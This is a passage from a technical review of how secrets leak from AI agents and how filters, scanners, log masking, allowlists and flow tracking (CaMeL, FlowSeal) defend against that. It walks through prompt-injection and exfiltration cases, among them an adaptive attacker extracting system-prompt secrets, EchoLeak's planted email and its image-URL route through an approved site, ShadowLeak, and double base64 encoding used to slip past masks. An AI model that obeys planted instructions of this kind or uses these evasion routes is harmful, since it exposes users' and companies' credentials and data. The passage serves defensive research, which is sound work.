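They attribute the increase on the general prompts to the words the filter blocked in users' messages. The output rule probably contributed too, because the passwords were ordinary words such as "impeccable". With only the short instruction, the models used the password innocently in 0.8% to 3.8% of their answers to harmless prompts, perhaps because it appeared in their system prompt. The string filter would have blocked those answers, which fits the prediction that false positives rise when listed words also occur in innocent text.

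One recent study appears to contradict the evidence that output filters fail against adaptive attackers. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, had one language model attack another that held three secrets in its system prompt. In each round, the attacker wrote ten attacks, saw the replies, and developed the most successful attacks further. The researchers, most of whom work for the testing company Swept AI, compared nine setups, ranging from no defence to several defences combined. Both attacker and defender used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters switched off.

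Every defence that relied on instructions to the model failed, the last one in round 277. Screening the attacker's messages with patterns and a second language model failed sooner, in round 39. In one case, the attacker switched to a near synonym after a phrase triggered a block, much as Weibo users do. But an output filter that blocked any reply containing parts of the system prompt allowed no leaks in three runs of 500 rounds, or 15,000 attacks.

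This result shows less than it seems to, because the study counted a leak only if the reply contained a secret, the chatbot's name or at least seven consecutive words of the system prompt. The filter searched for the same kind of match, so it would have blocked almost any reply that the study could count as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that encoded or reworded output could evade both the filter and the scoring.

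The same scoring also guided the attacker. A reply with a disguised secret scored zero, so the attacker had little reason to develop that approach further. But in the test, no way of asking got a plain copy of a secret past the filter. This supports the prediction that a filter that checks each message before it is sent catches nearly all listed text that arrives unaltered.

In the same study, a short test was also misleading. One defence put security rules at both the beginning and the end of the system prompt. After 25 rounds, its leak rate was 0.4%, and the worst leak was a fragment of the instructions. By round 277, the rate was 3.8% and the attacker had all three secrets. But a longer test of the output filter would not have corrected its score, because the scoring would still have missed disguised secrets. Rahman and Kim avoided this problem by scoring their trials with a program that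 could decode every encoding in the test, including those the filter could not.

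## How secret scanners and log masking handle ordinary leaks

Filtering is easier when nobody is trying to evade the filter. Developers often accidentally leave keys in code they share, and these keys usually appear in their normal form. Secret scanners look for them with the same kinds of pattern and randomness rules that an agent's filter can use.

### Keys with a recognisable format

Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019), in *How Bad Can It Git?*, searched public code on GitHub for leaked keys. They created ten sets of credentials for each of about 50 online services to learn which keys a pattern could recognise. Eleven services gave their keys a distinctive format. For example, the identifiers of Amazon's access keys began with "AKIA". They wrote patterns for 15 kinds of service key and four kinds of private cryptographic key. They left out passwords, which can be almost any string.

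The researchers then discarded matches that did not look random, such as "AKIAXXXEXAMPLEKEYXXX". A match failed if its entropy was far from the average for its type, if it contained a common word of five or more letters, or if it contained a run such as "AAAA" or "ABCD". About 99% of matches passed. The researchers call this figure precision, but it only measures how often the patterns agreed with their own filters.

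RSA private keys allow a better test because software can check whether a key is well formed. In one dataset, 99.7% of the 25,437 matches were well formed, so the pattern was precise. The extra filters added little, catching only 17 of the 67 malformed keys and rejecting 452 well-formed ones. A well-formed key can still be harmless, for instance if somebody created it only to test software. After examining 240 matches by hand, Meli and colleagues estimated that 89% of the secrets they had found were sensitive.

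They could not calculate recall, because nobody knows how many secrets GitHub contains. But when they ran the open-source scanner TruffleHog on the secrets they had found, it detected only 25% in one dataset and 29% in the other. They blamed these low rates on TruffleHog's weak set of patterns.

Finding one recognisable key can also help find others. Amazon's "AKIA" identifiers are used with a second key that has no distinctive format. For each kind of multi-part credential in the researchers' live search, at least 80% of the files with the recognisable part also had another part within five lines of it. An agent's filter could therefore check the text around each match.

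The check has to happen before publication. New files appeared in GitHub's search after a median of 20 seconds, and 81% of the leaked secrets were still there 16 days later.

### Nine scanners on the same code

*A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) compared nine scanners on 818 public code repositories containing 4,457 different known secrets. The table shows six of the scanners. Recall here is the share of different secrets that a scanner found anywhere in their repositories.

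| Scanner | Alarms | Precision | Recall, all secrets | Recall, private keys | Recall, service keys | Recall, passwords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gitleaks | 45,932 | 46% | 88% | 99% | 75% | 85% |
| SpectralOps | 1,547,994 | 0.3% | 67% | 77% | 55% | 55% |
| TruffleHog | 90,982 | 6% | 52% | 59% | 33% | 17% |
| Unnamed commercial scanner | 86,607 | 25% | 48% | 57% | 34% | 57% |
| ggshield (GitGuardian) | 167,046 | 19% | 46% | 53% | 44% | 15% |
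| GitHub's scanner | 1,721 | 75% | 36% | 33% | 38% | 23% |

No scanner had both high precision and high recall. GitHub's scanner raised few false alarms but missed almost two-thirds of the secrets, while SpectralOps raised more than 300 alarms for each correct one.

Many false alarms came from broad patterns. One rule treated anything ending in "key" or "token" as a secret, including "testkey". Randomness tests also made mistakes. "ThisIsAReallyLongString" has an entropy of about 4.1, the same as a random-looking 47-character string that Basak and colleagues give for comparison. Scanners missed secrets for more varied reasons. Some had no rule for a particular service, and ggshield skipped web pages to avoid false alarms, although web pages were among the files that most often contained secrets. One scanner's rules were more than a year old, which fits the prediction that lists go out of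 date without maintenance.

The benchmark probably makes recall look too high. Its creators found the secrets with 761 patterns, so it omits any secret that none of those patterns matched. This matters most for passwords, and the benchmark contains only 60 different passwords. But the reported precision may be too low, because the researchers counted an alarm as false whenever the benchmark did not list the secret.

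The secrets in this benchmark date from November 2022 or earlier, and those in the study by Meli and colleagues from April 2018 or earlier. Both studies therefore mainly measure mistakes that people made before coding agents became common. An agent that pastes a key into a file leaves the same string for a scanner to find, but agents may make this mistake more often than people do, or in different places.

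### How an undisguised key can get through

Even a scanner with the right pattern can miss a key because of the characters around it. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) generated keys from a scanner's patterns and placed them in different surroundings, such as a quoted value, a web address or a settings file. In ten kinds of surroundings, Mishra's own scanner detected at least 99.7% of keys under the correct rule. But five kinds of key could end in a hyphen, and when they did, the scanner detected 52% of them.

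The patterns for these keys ended with a word-boundary marker, which requires a letter, digit or underscore on one side and some other character on the other. There is no such boundary between a hyphen and a quotation mark, so patterns that required an exact length always failed there. Patterns that allowed varying lengths usually matched the key without its last character, which is enough to block a message. Keys for the email service SendGrid have an exact length, and one in 64 ends in a hyphen, so the scanner silently missed about 1.6% of them. Northwick's keys don't have this problem because they end in a letter or digit.

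Gitleaks had an unrelated defect that made it miss six of the nine kinds of key it could otherwise detect. It accepted a key only if one of certain characters followed it. TruffleHog had neither defect but recognised the fewest kinds of key. Mishra does not rank the three scanners, because they had only ten kinds of key in common and the differences in recall were not statistically significant.

These results limit the prediction that a filter catches nearly all listed text that arrives unaltered. It holds only if the rule works wherever the text can appear. Faults in the rules are easy to overlook in testing. Mishra's first tests stored each key under the name "SECRET", which triggered a general rule and made detection look perfect. Mishra's first fix solved the hyphen problem but broke two rules in another situation.

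Scanners can also miss keys because they usually check stored source code, and software may insert keys later, when it builds a website or when the site loads its settings. Gorijala (2026), in *Secrets That Survive Everything*, examined about 2,000 web applications at one organisation and found that 113 sent working credentials to visitors' browsers. The organisation's earlier checks had missed all of these.

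Gorijala then ran nine scanners directly on the content that the applications sent out, which contained 194 credentials. TruffleHog did best among the scanners that only read the text, with a recall of 36.6% and a precision of 89.9%. Gorijala's own scanner, which also examined what the application did as it ran, reached a recall of 77.8%. Together, the nine scanners missed 27 of the credentials (13.9%). The results come from a single organisation that relied heavily on Microsoft's cloud, and Gorijala both built the best scanner and ran the test.

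Some applications stored their settings in encrypted form next to the decryption key, and every text-only scanner missed the credentials in those settings. Because ordinary software encrypts, compresses and encodes data, an accidental leak can be as hard to read as a deliberately disguised one.

TruffleHog's precision was 6% in one comparison and 90% in the other. The two comparisons used different versions, settings and test material, so they don't show that the scanner improved fifteenfold. An operator has to test a scanner on an agent's output to know how well it will perform there.

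### Checking whether a key works

Some scanners, including TruffleHog, can send a suspected key to the service that would have issued it. If the service accepts the key, the alarm is correct and the leak is urgent. A rejection is weaker evidence that the alarm is false, because the owner may have restricted where the key can be used.

The check sends the string to another company and uses a credential that may belong to somebody else. Meli and colleagues decided against it partly because a test could cost the owner money or use up their quota. It also needs a network connection, which Mishra's test system did not have, so those results don't show how well TruffleHog performs with the check on. For its own keys, Northwick can simply compare a suspected key with its records, without contacting anybody.

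A language model can also separate real secrets from false matches among the candidates that patterns find. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a small Meta model to do this and tested it on 3,000 candidates, half of them real secrets. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.985. Accepting every candidate would have given a precision of 50%.

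In practice, genuine secrets rarely make up half of the candidates. They made up only 15% in the benchmark that Basak and colleagues used. If the model's precision and recall were both 98.5% on the balanced sample, its precision on a set like that would be about 92%. That would still be much better than most of the scanners in the table, but the model cannot recover secrets that the patterns missed.

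### Names, addresses and account numbers

Names and addresses lack the fixed length and checksum of card numbers, so detectors of personal data usually rely on a trained model to find them. OpenAI released a small one, Privacy Filter, which people can run on their own computers. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports 94% precision and 98% recall, counted by token, on a large synthetic collection. On credentials in real code, it reports 75% precision and 96.5% recall.

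They also tested how much the model depends on context. Some short English examples described the data first, as in "This is my home landline number", while others contained only the data.

| Kind of data | Recall, described first | Recall, data alone | Precision, described first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account numbers, including cards | 100% | 79.7% | 89.4% |
| Email addresses | 100% | 96.2% | 97.5% |
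| Names | 99.4% | 88.5% | 91.2% |
| Phone numbers | 91.9% | 31.8% | 99.3% |
| Dates | 89.4% | 22.0% | 100% |
| Passwords and keys | 70.8% | 36.1% | 98.7% |
| Street addresses | 41.4% | 21.4% | 98.9% |

The model did far worse on addresses than on account numbers, as one would expect, but about as well on names. These examples were simple, though, and the researchers warn that the model can miss uncommon names, initials and names that follow regional customs. In eleven other languages, overall recall on similar examples was roughly 14 to 24 percentage points lower than in English.

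The model had more trouble with longer text. In one test, a speaker announced that "marigold" would stand for an account number and gave the number much later. The further apart the two statements were, the more often the model missed the number. On a collection of legal and medical questions, its precision was 41% and its recall 80%, partly because the collection counted only the questioner's own details as personal. After further training on a tenth of the collection's training examples, both rose to 96%. An operator with its own labelled examples could train the model the same way.

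The model can detect some disguised data that ordinary patterns miss. For data spelled out with the phonetic alphabet, like the fourth form of Northwick's key, its recall was 69%, but its precision was only 27% because words such as "charlie" and "oscar" look like names.

### Nine leaks among a thousand false alarms

Suppose a company's agents produce a million outputs a day and ten of them contain a real leak. A filter with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would catch nine of the leaks and also flag about 1,000 outputs that contain none. Its precision would be about 0.9%, meaning that roughly one alarm in 112 is correct.

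If a reviewer spends one minute on each alarm, the day's alarms take about 17 hours to read. Better recall would hardly help, since a filter that caught every leak would find only one more. For half the alarms to be correct, the filter could raise no more than nine false alarms per million outputs. Basak and colleagues cite a warning that people who get too many false alarms may stop using the tool.

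Patterns for keys with a fixed format come much closer to that limit. Meli and colleagues found matches in 100,179 of the 2.3 billion files they scanned in one snapshot of GitHub. Most of the matches were genuine, but even if all had been false, the rate would be 43 false alarms per million files. Mishra's scanner, which also used a randomness test, raised ten alarms, all false, on 292,527 lines of ordinary open-source code, or about 34 per million lines. Both rates are far below 0.1%, though an agent's output may contain more random-looking strings than these files did.

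Personal data is harder to filter because its presence in a message isn't always a leak. An agent that writes to customers has to use their names and addresses. A filter can recognise a name correctly without establishing whether the recipient may see it. Masking needs no reviewer, but masking the customer's own address in a delivery notice makes the notice useless.

### What log masking looks for

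Log masking is an almost ideal use for an exact-match denylist. Software projects often use a build system to test and package their code automatically. Build jobs may need keys, and whatever their programs print goes into a log, which anybody may be able to read if the project is public. GitHub's build system, GitHub Actions, therefore searches each log for the secrets the project has registered and masks them. Because it has their exact values, it should raise very few false alarms.

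GitHub's *Secure use reference* warns that masking is not guaranteed, because a program can change a secret in many ways. For example, Northwick might register a whole block of settings, such as a user name and a key, as one secret. If a program prints only the key, the exact match fails because the log does not contain the whole block. GitHub therefore advises users to register each value separately, along with anything a job derives from a secret, such as a temporary login token.

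According to GitHub's *Secrets*, the mask can hide only the secrets that the current job uses. Any other secret would go unmasked unless it matched one of the built-in patterns listed in GitHub's *Secrets reference*. These include patterns for GitHub's own tokens, several kinds of Microsoft cloud key and the addresses that programs use to log in to databases.

According to an older GitHub guide, masking looked for exact copies of a secret and for common encodings such as base64. The newer reference tells users to register the base64 form themselves. But base64 converts three characters at a time, so the encoded form depends on where the secret begins in the text. The start of Northwick's key, "nwk_7Q", becomes "bndrXzdR". With an equals sign in front, "=nwk_7" becomes "PW53a183". A mask that lists only the first form misses the second. An operator can register forms for all three possible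 alignments, but they cover only one layer of encoding.

The rules of GitHub's bug bounty, which pays people who report security flaws, describe masking as a way to prevent accidental disclosure. The older guide calls it "not a true security boundary", and a newer GitHub page repeats the warning. The newer page's example prints the first four characters of a secret on one line and the rest on the next, so neither line matches the registered secret.

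### The tj-actions attack

In March 2025, attackers used build logs to expose secrets. They took over tj-actions/changed-files, a component that projects add to their builds to find out which files have changed. According to GitHub's security advisory, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the attack affected more than 23,000 repositories. The attackers changed the component's existing version labels to point to malicious code, so a project could run that code without updating anything.

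The malicious code searched the build computer's memory for secrets and printed them in the log. It first converted them to base64, according to the copy of the advisory at CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer security centre. Daily Security Review's *GitHub Action Supply Chain Attack Exposes CI/CD Secrets* quotes the security company Wiz as saying that the code applied base64 twice. In public projects, anyone who opened the log could copy the text and decode it.

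According to GitHub's description, masking should have hidden plain copies of the registered secrets, and possibly copies encoded once in base64, but it did not hide the copies encoded twice. If the attackers had encoded Northwick's key twice, the log would have contained 56 characters beginning "Ym5kclh6", which match neither the key nor its base64 form. A single layer might also have evaded the mask if the key's position in the encoded text produced a form that the mask did not list. A scanner with patterns for common keys would also have missed the doubly encoded text unless it decoded both layers.

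A project exposed its secrets to strangers only if it ran the malicious version on 14 or 15 March and its logs were public, so the figure of 23,000 is not a count of leaks. StepSecurity, the security company that discovered the attack, found several public projects with leaked secrets in their logs. The GCVE vulnerability database, citing the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists the flaw as exploited and lists Amazon access keys, GitHub tokens and RSA private keys among the secrets at risk.

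StepSecurity found no evidence that the malicious code had sent the secrets to another computer, according to Security Affairs' *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files was compromised in supply chain attack*. The attackers could already read the secrets in the public log. An agent that writes to a public log or code repository can expose secrets the same way, even if it cannot contact unapproved websites. StepSecurity noticed the attack because its monitoring software detected a connection to an unexpected address, probably when the malicious code downloaded its script.

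## Controls that can supplement or replace a word list

A denylist can block a secret only if it matches the secret in the text. An operator can improve this matching, or add controls that rely on something else, such as where a message is going or where its contents came from.

| Control | What it has to recognise | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Denylist | A listed string or pattern | Upkeep and false alarms |
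| Denylist after decoding | A listed string in a known disguise | One decoder per disguise |
| Filter that judges meaning | A text that gives something private away | Another model call, wrongly blocked answers |
| Destination allowlist | An approved address | No access to other addresses |
| Withholding the data | Which data the task needs | Tasks that need more data fail |
| Human approval | A harmful request, as a person sees it | Time and attention |
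| Flow tracking | The origin of each piece of data | Blocked tasks, more computing, a redesigned agent |

### Decoding before matching

Decoding requires the smallest change to an existing filter. It causes almost no extra false alarms for a known key, but Rahman and Kim's test showed that it works only on the disguises it covers.

The filter must also interpret text the way the receiving software will. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and files, had a gap of this kind. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the security company Aim Security exploited it in a test. The testers sent an email with planted instructions, phrased as a request to a human reader so that Microsoft's injection detector would not flag them. When an employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email and followed the instructions to put confidential data into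 a web address in its reply.

Copilot's output filter removed outside links written in the usual notation but missed those with the address on a separate line, which the markup language Copilot used also allows. Microsoft could add a rule for the second notation. A more general solution is to let the display software interpret the reply first, then check every address it is about to open.

Decoding one message at a time doesn't help if the agent splits a secret across several. Lan and colleagues recommend looking for connections between requests. A filter could, for example, store the recent requests to each destination and search them together, though an attacker with several destinations could still divide the secret among them.

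### Filters that judge meaning

Some private facts contain no string that an operator could have listed. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to note the date of an appointment and, in another session, mentions the code of the programme they booked. Later, the agent reads a public directory that lists that code as counselling at a particular clinic. Together, the three records reveal that the user is going to counselling at that clinic on that date.

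Putting any one of these items on the word list would be a mistake, because the date belongs in the user's calendar, the code means nothing by itself and the clinic's name is public. A rule that matches all three together could catch the sensitive fact they reveal, but only if somebody had already inferred it. When the agent stored the date, nobody could know that a later record would make it sensitive.

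The researchers built a benchmark, MemJoin, from 288 invented cases like this. They ran it on six memory systems, with a small Qwen model answering an ordinary request three times per case. In 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, at least two of the three answers revealed the whole fact, although the request did not require it and nobody was attacking.

A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then checked each answer and could keep it, delete parts of it or replace it with a refusal. Complete disclosures fell from 546 to 5 in 5,184 answers. On the 204 tasks scored only for their content, refusals rose from 10.4% to 13.3%. Task completion fell from 13.6% to 12.0%, which could be due to chance. Because completion was so low even without the filter, the test provides little evidence about how much the filter would reduce completion for an agent that usually succeeds.

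The 99% is also a favourable estimate. The checking model received a description of what each recipient was allowed to know and which kinds of detail were off limits, and few operators could write that for every message. The figure counts only answers that revealed the service, the place and the date together, so it excludes an answer that mentioned just the counselling. The checking model was also one of the three graders, although at least two had to agree on every grade.

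A filter that judges meaning can catch facts that no word list contains, but it isn't reliable against a sender who adapts to it. Nobody in MemJoin tried to evade the filter, and in Chauhan and Revankar's tests, Meta's safety classifier missed most of the slow leaks.

### Allowlists of destinations

An allowlist of destinations blocks a request to any unlisted site, even if the secret in it is encrypted, because the check depends only on where the request is going.

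Most tests of leaks examine what an agent writes to its user. Lan and colleagues instead measured network traffic, with a server that logged every request the agent sent it. Requests reached the server in 423 of 480 runs (88%) with their planted web pages, and in none of 120 runs with harmless pages. A test of the replies alone would have found only about 21 of the 423 leaks, because the other replies looked harmless. The agent used a small model and had the secret in plain view, so the 88% rate is weak evidence of how often the same attack would succeed against current models.

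A further test compared defences in 30 runs each. Telling the model to ignore instructions from web pages reduced leaks from 100% to 66.7% of runs. Marking web content as untrusted had no effect on its own, but combining the two reduced leaks to 56.7%. The domain allowlist blocked every request, although the agent still tried to send one in each run.

The same test also included two text filters, and nothing leaked with either. One looked for words such as "api_key" and "password" in web addresses, but it was triggered in only 23.3% of runs. The researchers suggest that the model sometimes encoded the data, but encoded data should have passed the filter and reached their server, and none did. The other filter was set to block random-looking values with an entropy above 4.0, but it never blocked any. It would have let through the paper's example key, which has an entropy of only 3.85. Something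 other than the two filters must have prevented many of the leaks, so the results are poor evidence that either filter works.

An approved site can also carry data out, as the rest of the EchoLeak attack shows. The testers had Copilot present the address as the location of an image. The employee's software loads images automatically, so the data would leave without a click. Microsoft permitted images only from approved sites, but one of these, a Teams service, fetched other addresses on request. The testers routed the image request through it, and the data reached their server.

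Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft fixed it in May, before the details became public in June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

Lan and colleagues describe other ways to get past an allowlist, such as hacked pages on legitimate sites and links that redirect visitors elsewhere. A permitted service may also deliver messages to strangers. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent may send email, planted instructions can make it send the data in a plausible email. An operator can narrow the list by approving only particular recipients or accounts. For example, Northwick could let its agent write to the company's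 own GitHub repositories but no others.

The allowlist also has to apply to the servers that send the agent's requests. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research. The attacker hid an instruction in an email for the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing the data. The request came from the provider's servers, so it might never appear in the user's browser or the company's own monitoring. A company that uses such a service depends on the provider to restrict where the agent can connect.

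### Keeping data from the agent

An operator can often avoid giving an agent the secret. Northwick's agent could write a request without the API key, and the software that sends the request could add the key. Planted text then couldn't make the model reveal the key in any encoding, unless a service repeated the key in an error message that the agent could read. The agent could still misuse the access that the key provides, for instance by downloading and sending customer records.

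This approach works less well for information the agent needs to do its job. Yang and colleagues tried several ways of withholding data in MemJoin. Masking personal details before the model saw them eliminated the disclosures that the benchmark counts, but with one memory system it reduced task completion from 20.2% to 5.2%. Giving the model only the most relevant record also eliminated these disclosures and reduced completion less, from 20.1% to 13.2%.

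When the names and codes that linked one record to another were also replaced, the share of cases with a disclosure fell from 13.9% to 5.6% with the same memory system. Completion hardly changed, but refusals nearly doubled, from 7.2% to 14.1%. The model needed some of those links for legitimate work.

### Asking a person

A person who approves each outgoing message can use knowledge that no filter has, such as whether a customer asked for a file. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval as a way for users to decide what an agent may do.

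Approvals can become routine. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, an article about a system that tracks an agent's data, warns that people who get too many requests may start saying yes to everything. Lan and colleagues add that approving every network request would remove much of the benefit of automation, and that users often can't tell which requests are harmful. In their example, the planted text described the leak as a connection check. Neither Willison nor Lan and colleagues measured how often people approve harmful requests, so the size of the problem is unclear.

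Human approval is more useful if the agent seldom asks for it and shows the exact data and recipient. Even then, a person can recognise a customer's record but can't tell what base64 text contains. Approval also doesn't help if the software sends data without asking, as happened in EchoLeak when the software loaded an image.

### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow control tags each piece of data with its origin or permitted readers, and checks the tags before an action. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others introduced at Google DeepMind in 2025, applies this method to agents. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's two language models. The privileged model plans the work and never reads untrusted content, which is left to a quarantined model that has no tools.

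Suppose a user writes, "Find Bob's address in my last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting." CaMeL then works as follows:

1. The privileged model reads only this request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract the address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and tags it as untrusted.
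3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. Planted text can make it return the wrong one but can't add a step to the program.
4. The interpreter tags the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending, the interpreter applies the operator's rule for that tool. If the rule requires a trusted recipient, it blocks the message or asks the user.

The same method can protect a secret. If Northwick tags its key as readable only inside the company, the tag also applies to anything the program derives from the key, including a base64 copy or a four-character piece. The main advantage over a denylist is that the operator doesn't have to anticipate how the key might be altered.

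### How well CaMeL works

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, which combines 97 ordinary office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with attacks that plant instructions in what the agent reads. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in the original tests, with comparable task performance. Later tests confirmed the security but found a much larger loss of usefulness.

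*SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL on the full benchmark. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) ran it on the banking tasks with two models, with and without the operator's rules. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) used newly written attacks, probably about 40, since all its rates are multiples of 2.5%.

| Test of CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*, all tasks | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) |
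| Garby and colleagues, banking, rules off | 5 of 622 | 66 of 96 (69%) |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, rules on | 0 of 588 | 36 of 96 (38%) |
| *The Devil is in the Context*, new attacks | 2.5% | 27.5% |

In the banking test, separating the two models stopped most attacks, because about two-thirds of them needed a step that the program for the user's task would never contain. The rules stopped the few attacks that remained, but they also nearly halved the number of completed tasks. The rules matter more when an attacker can succeed by changing a value, such as the recipient of a payment that the user did request.

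CaMeL's low completion rates should be read with some caution. *SecureClaw* compared CaMeL with its own system and had to adapt CaMeL's software to its test. Garby and colleagues also compared CaMeL with a system of their own. CaMeL also needs unusually precise descriptions of each tool, because the privileged model has to write its program before seeing what the tools return.

PromptArmor, a filter that uses a language model to remove planted instructions from what an agent reads, allowed 7.5% of the new attacks, but the agent completed 90% of tasks. If there were 40 attacks, three succeeded against PromptArmor and one against CaMeL. That difference is too small to rank the two on security, but the difference in tasks completed is much clearer.

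### Why flow rules block useful work

When a user asks an agent to pay a bill that arrived as a file, the amount and account number come from an untrusted source, so a strict rule forbids the payment even if the bill is genuine. Garby and colleagues therefore let their agent's planning model write exceptions into its program before it reads any outside data. With GPT-5.2, this agent completed 36 of 48 banking runs, compared with 18 for CaMeL with its rules on. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Flow tracking can't detect that the file is fraudulent, because the user asked the agent to use its contents.

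False alarms also occur when tracking is too coarse. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested another flow tracker, FIDES, on 140 cases in which untrusted data did not influence the agent's action. FIDES flagged 94 of them (67%). It also missed 23 of 40 cases in which the data influenced the action only indirectly, by affecting which step the program took. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing tracker.

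CaMeL also has indirect gaps of this kind. Garby and colleagues describe a program in which a variable left unchanged reveals whether a bank balance exceeds a threshold. CaMeL tags a variable only when the program changes it, so this one stays untagged and the program may send it. Another gap is that the software that retries a failed program can detect whether a rule blocked the last attempt. That reveals one bit about the secret, and enough retries can reveal all of it.

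Tags can also disappear when one agent passes text to another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, asked three CaMeL agents to summarise job applications from a database and send the summary to a colleague. One database entry contained planted instructions. The coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by passing instructions and data separately and keeping the tags on the data.

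On a larger set of tasks for several agents, ordinary CaMeL without rules reduced the average attack success rate across five models from 12.9% to 0.2%, and the improved version reduced it to zero. Most of the 12.9% came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might succeed. On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, so the loss may shrink as models improve.

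Flow tracking also costs more to run. In a test with small models, *CapLite* (2026) found that CaMeL used 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for an unprotected agent. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, calls to paid models cost $5.40 with CaMeL and $76.07 with FIDES. The unprotected agent ran on a local model and made no paid calls.

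A less radical design leaves the agent unchanged and puts checks around its tools. FlowSeal, from *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, tags private records with their owner and checks every call that writes or shares something. In one attack, an outsider disguised the request as ordinary teamwork by asking the agent to fill in its part of a shared document. FlowSeal reduced leaks from 52.2% to 0.5%. With FlowSeal, the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% with the best of the other defences.

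FlowSeal can even stop leaks that involve no sensitive text. If an outsider asks an agent to clean up a list of real and invented records, the entries the agent refuses to delete show which ones are real. In a test with live Gmail and Notion accounts, this trick got 34.7% of the private items past a defence that relied on a model's judgement, and none past FlowSeal. FlowSeal still uses a language model to compare the outgoing text with the protected records, and its developers did not design it to stop prompt injection.

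### What a denylist still adds

A denylist remains useful alongside these controls because it fails in different cases. An allowlist lets an agent email an approved customer even if the agent has accidentally pasted another customer's API key into the message. A flow tracker depends on tags, so it can miss a forgotten password in an old file that nobody tagged. A pattern rule can catch both the key and the password if they have a recognisable format, and it doesn't require a second model or a redesign of the agent.

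The same applies to a permitted route that turns out to be unsafe. In an attack like EchoLeak, a denylist that checked the image's URL would have caught an unaltered key being sent to an approved Microsoft site, but it would have missed most confidential documents, altered or not.

A filter match can also alert the operator. If a live key appears in an outgoing web address, the operator can stop the agent, replace the key and look for the text that caused the request. The alert is useful even if another control has already blocked the message, because an allowlist that silently refuses a connection doesn't show what the agent was trying to send.

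Northwick could also reduce the number of approvals by requiring a person to approve a message only when it contains a listed pattern or goes to a new recipient. Most messages would then pass without interrupting anyone, but an encoded secret sent to a familiar address would also get through.
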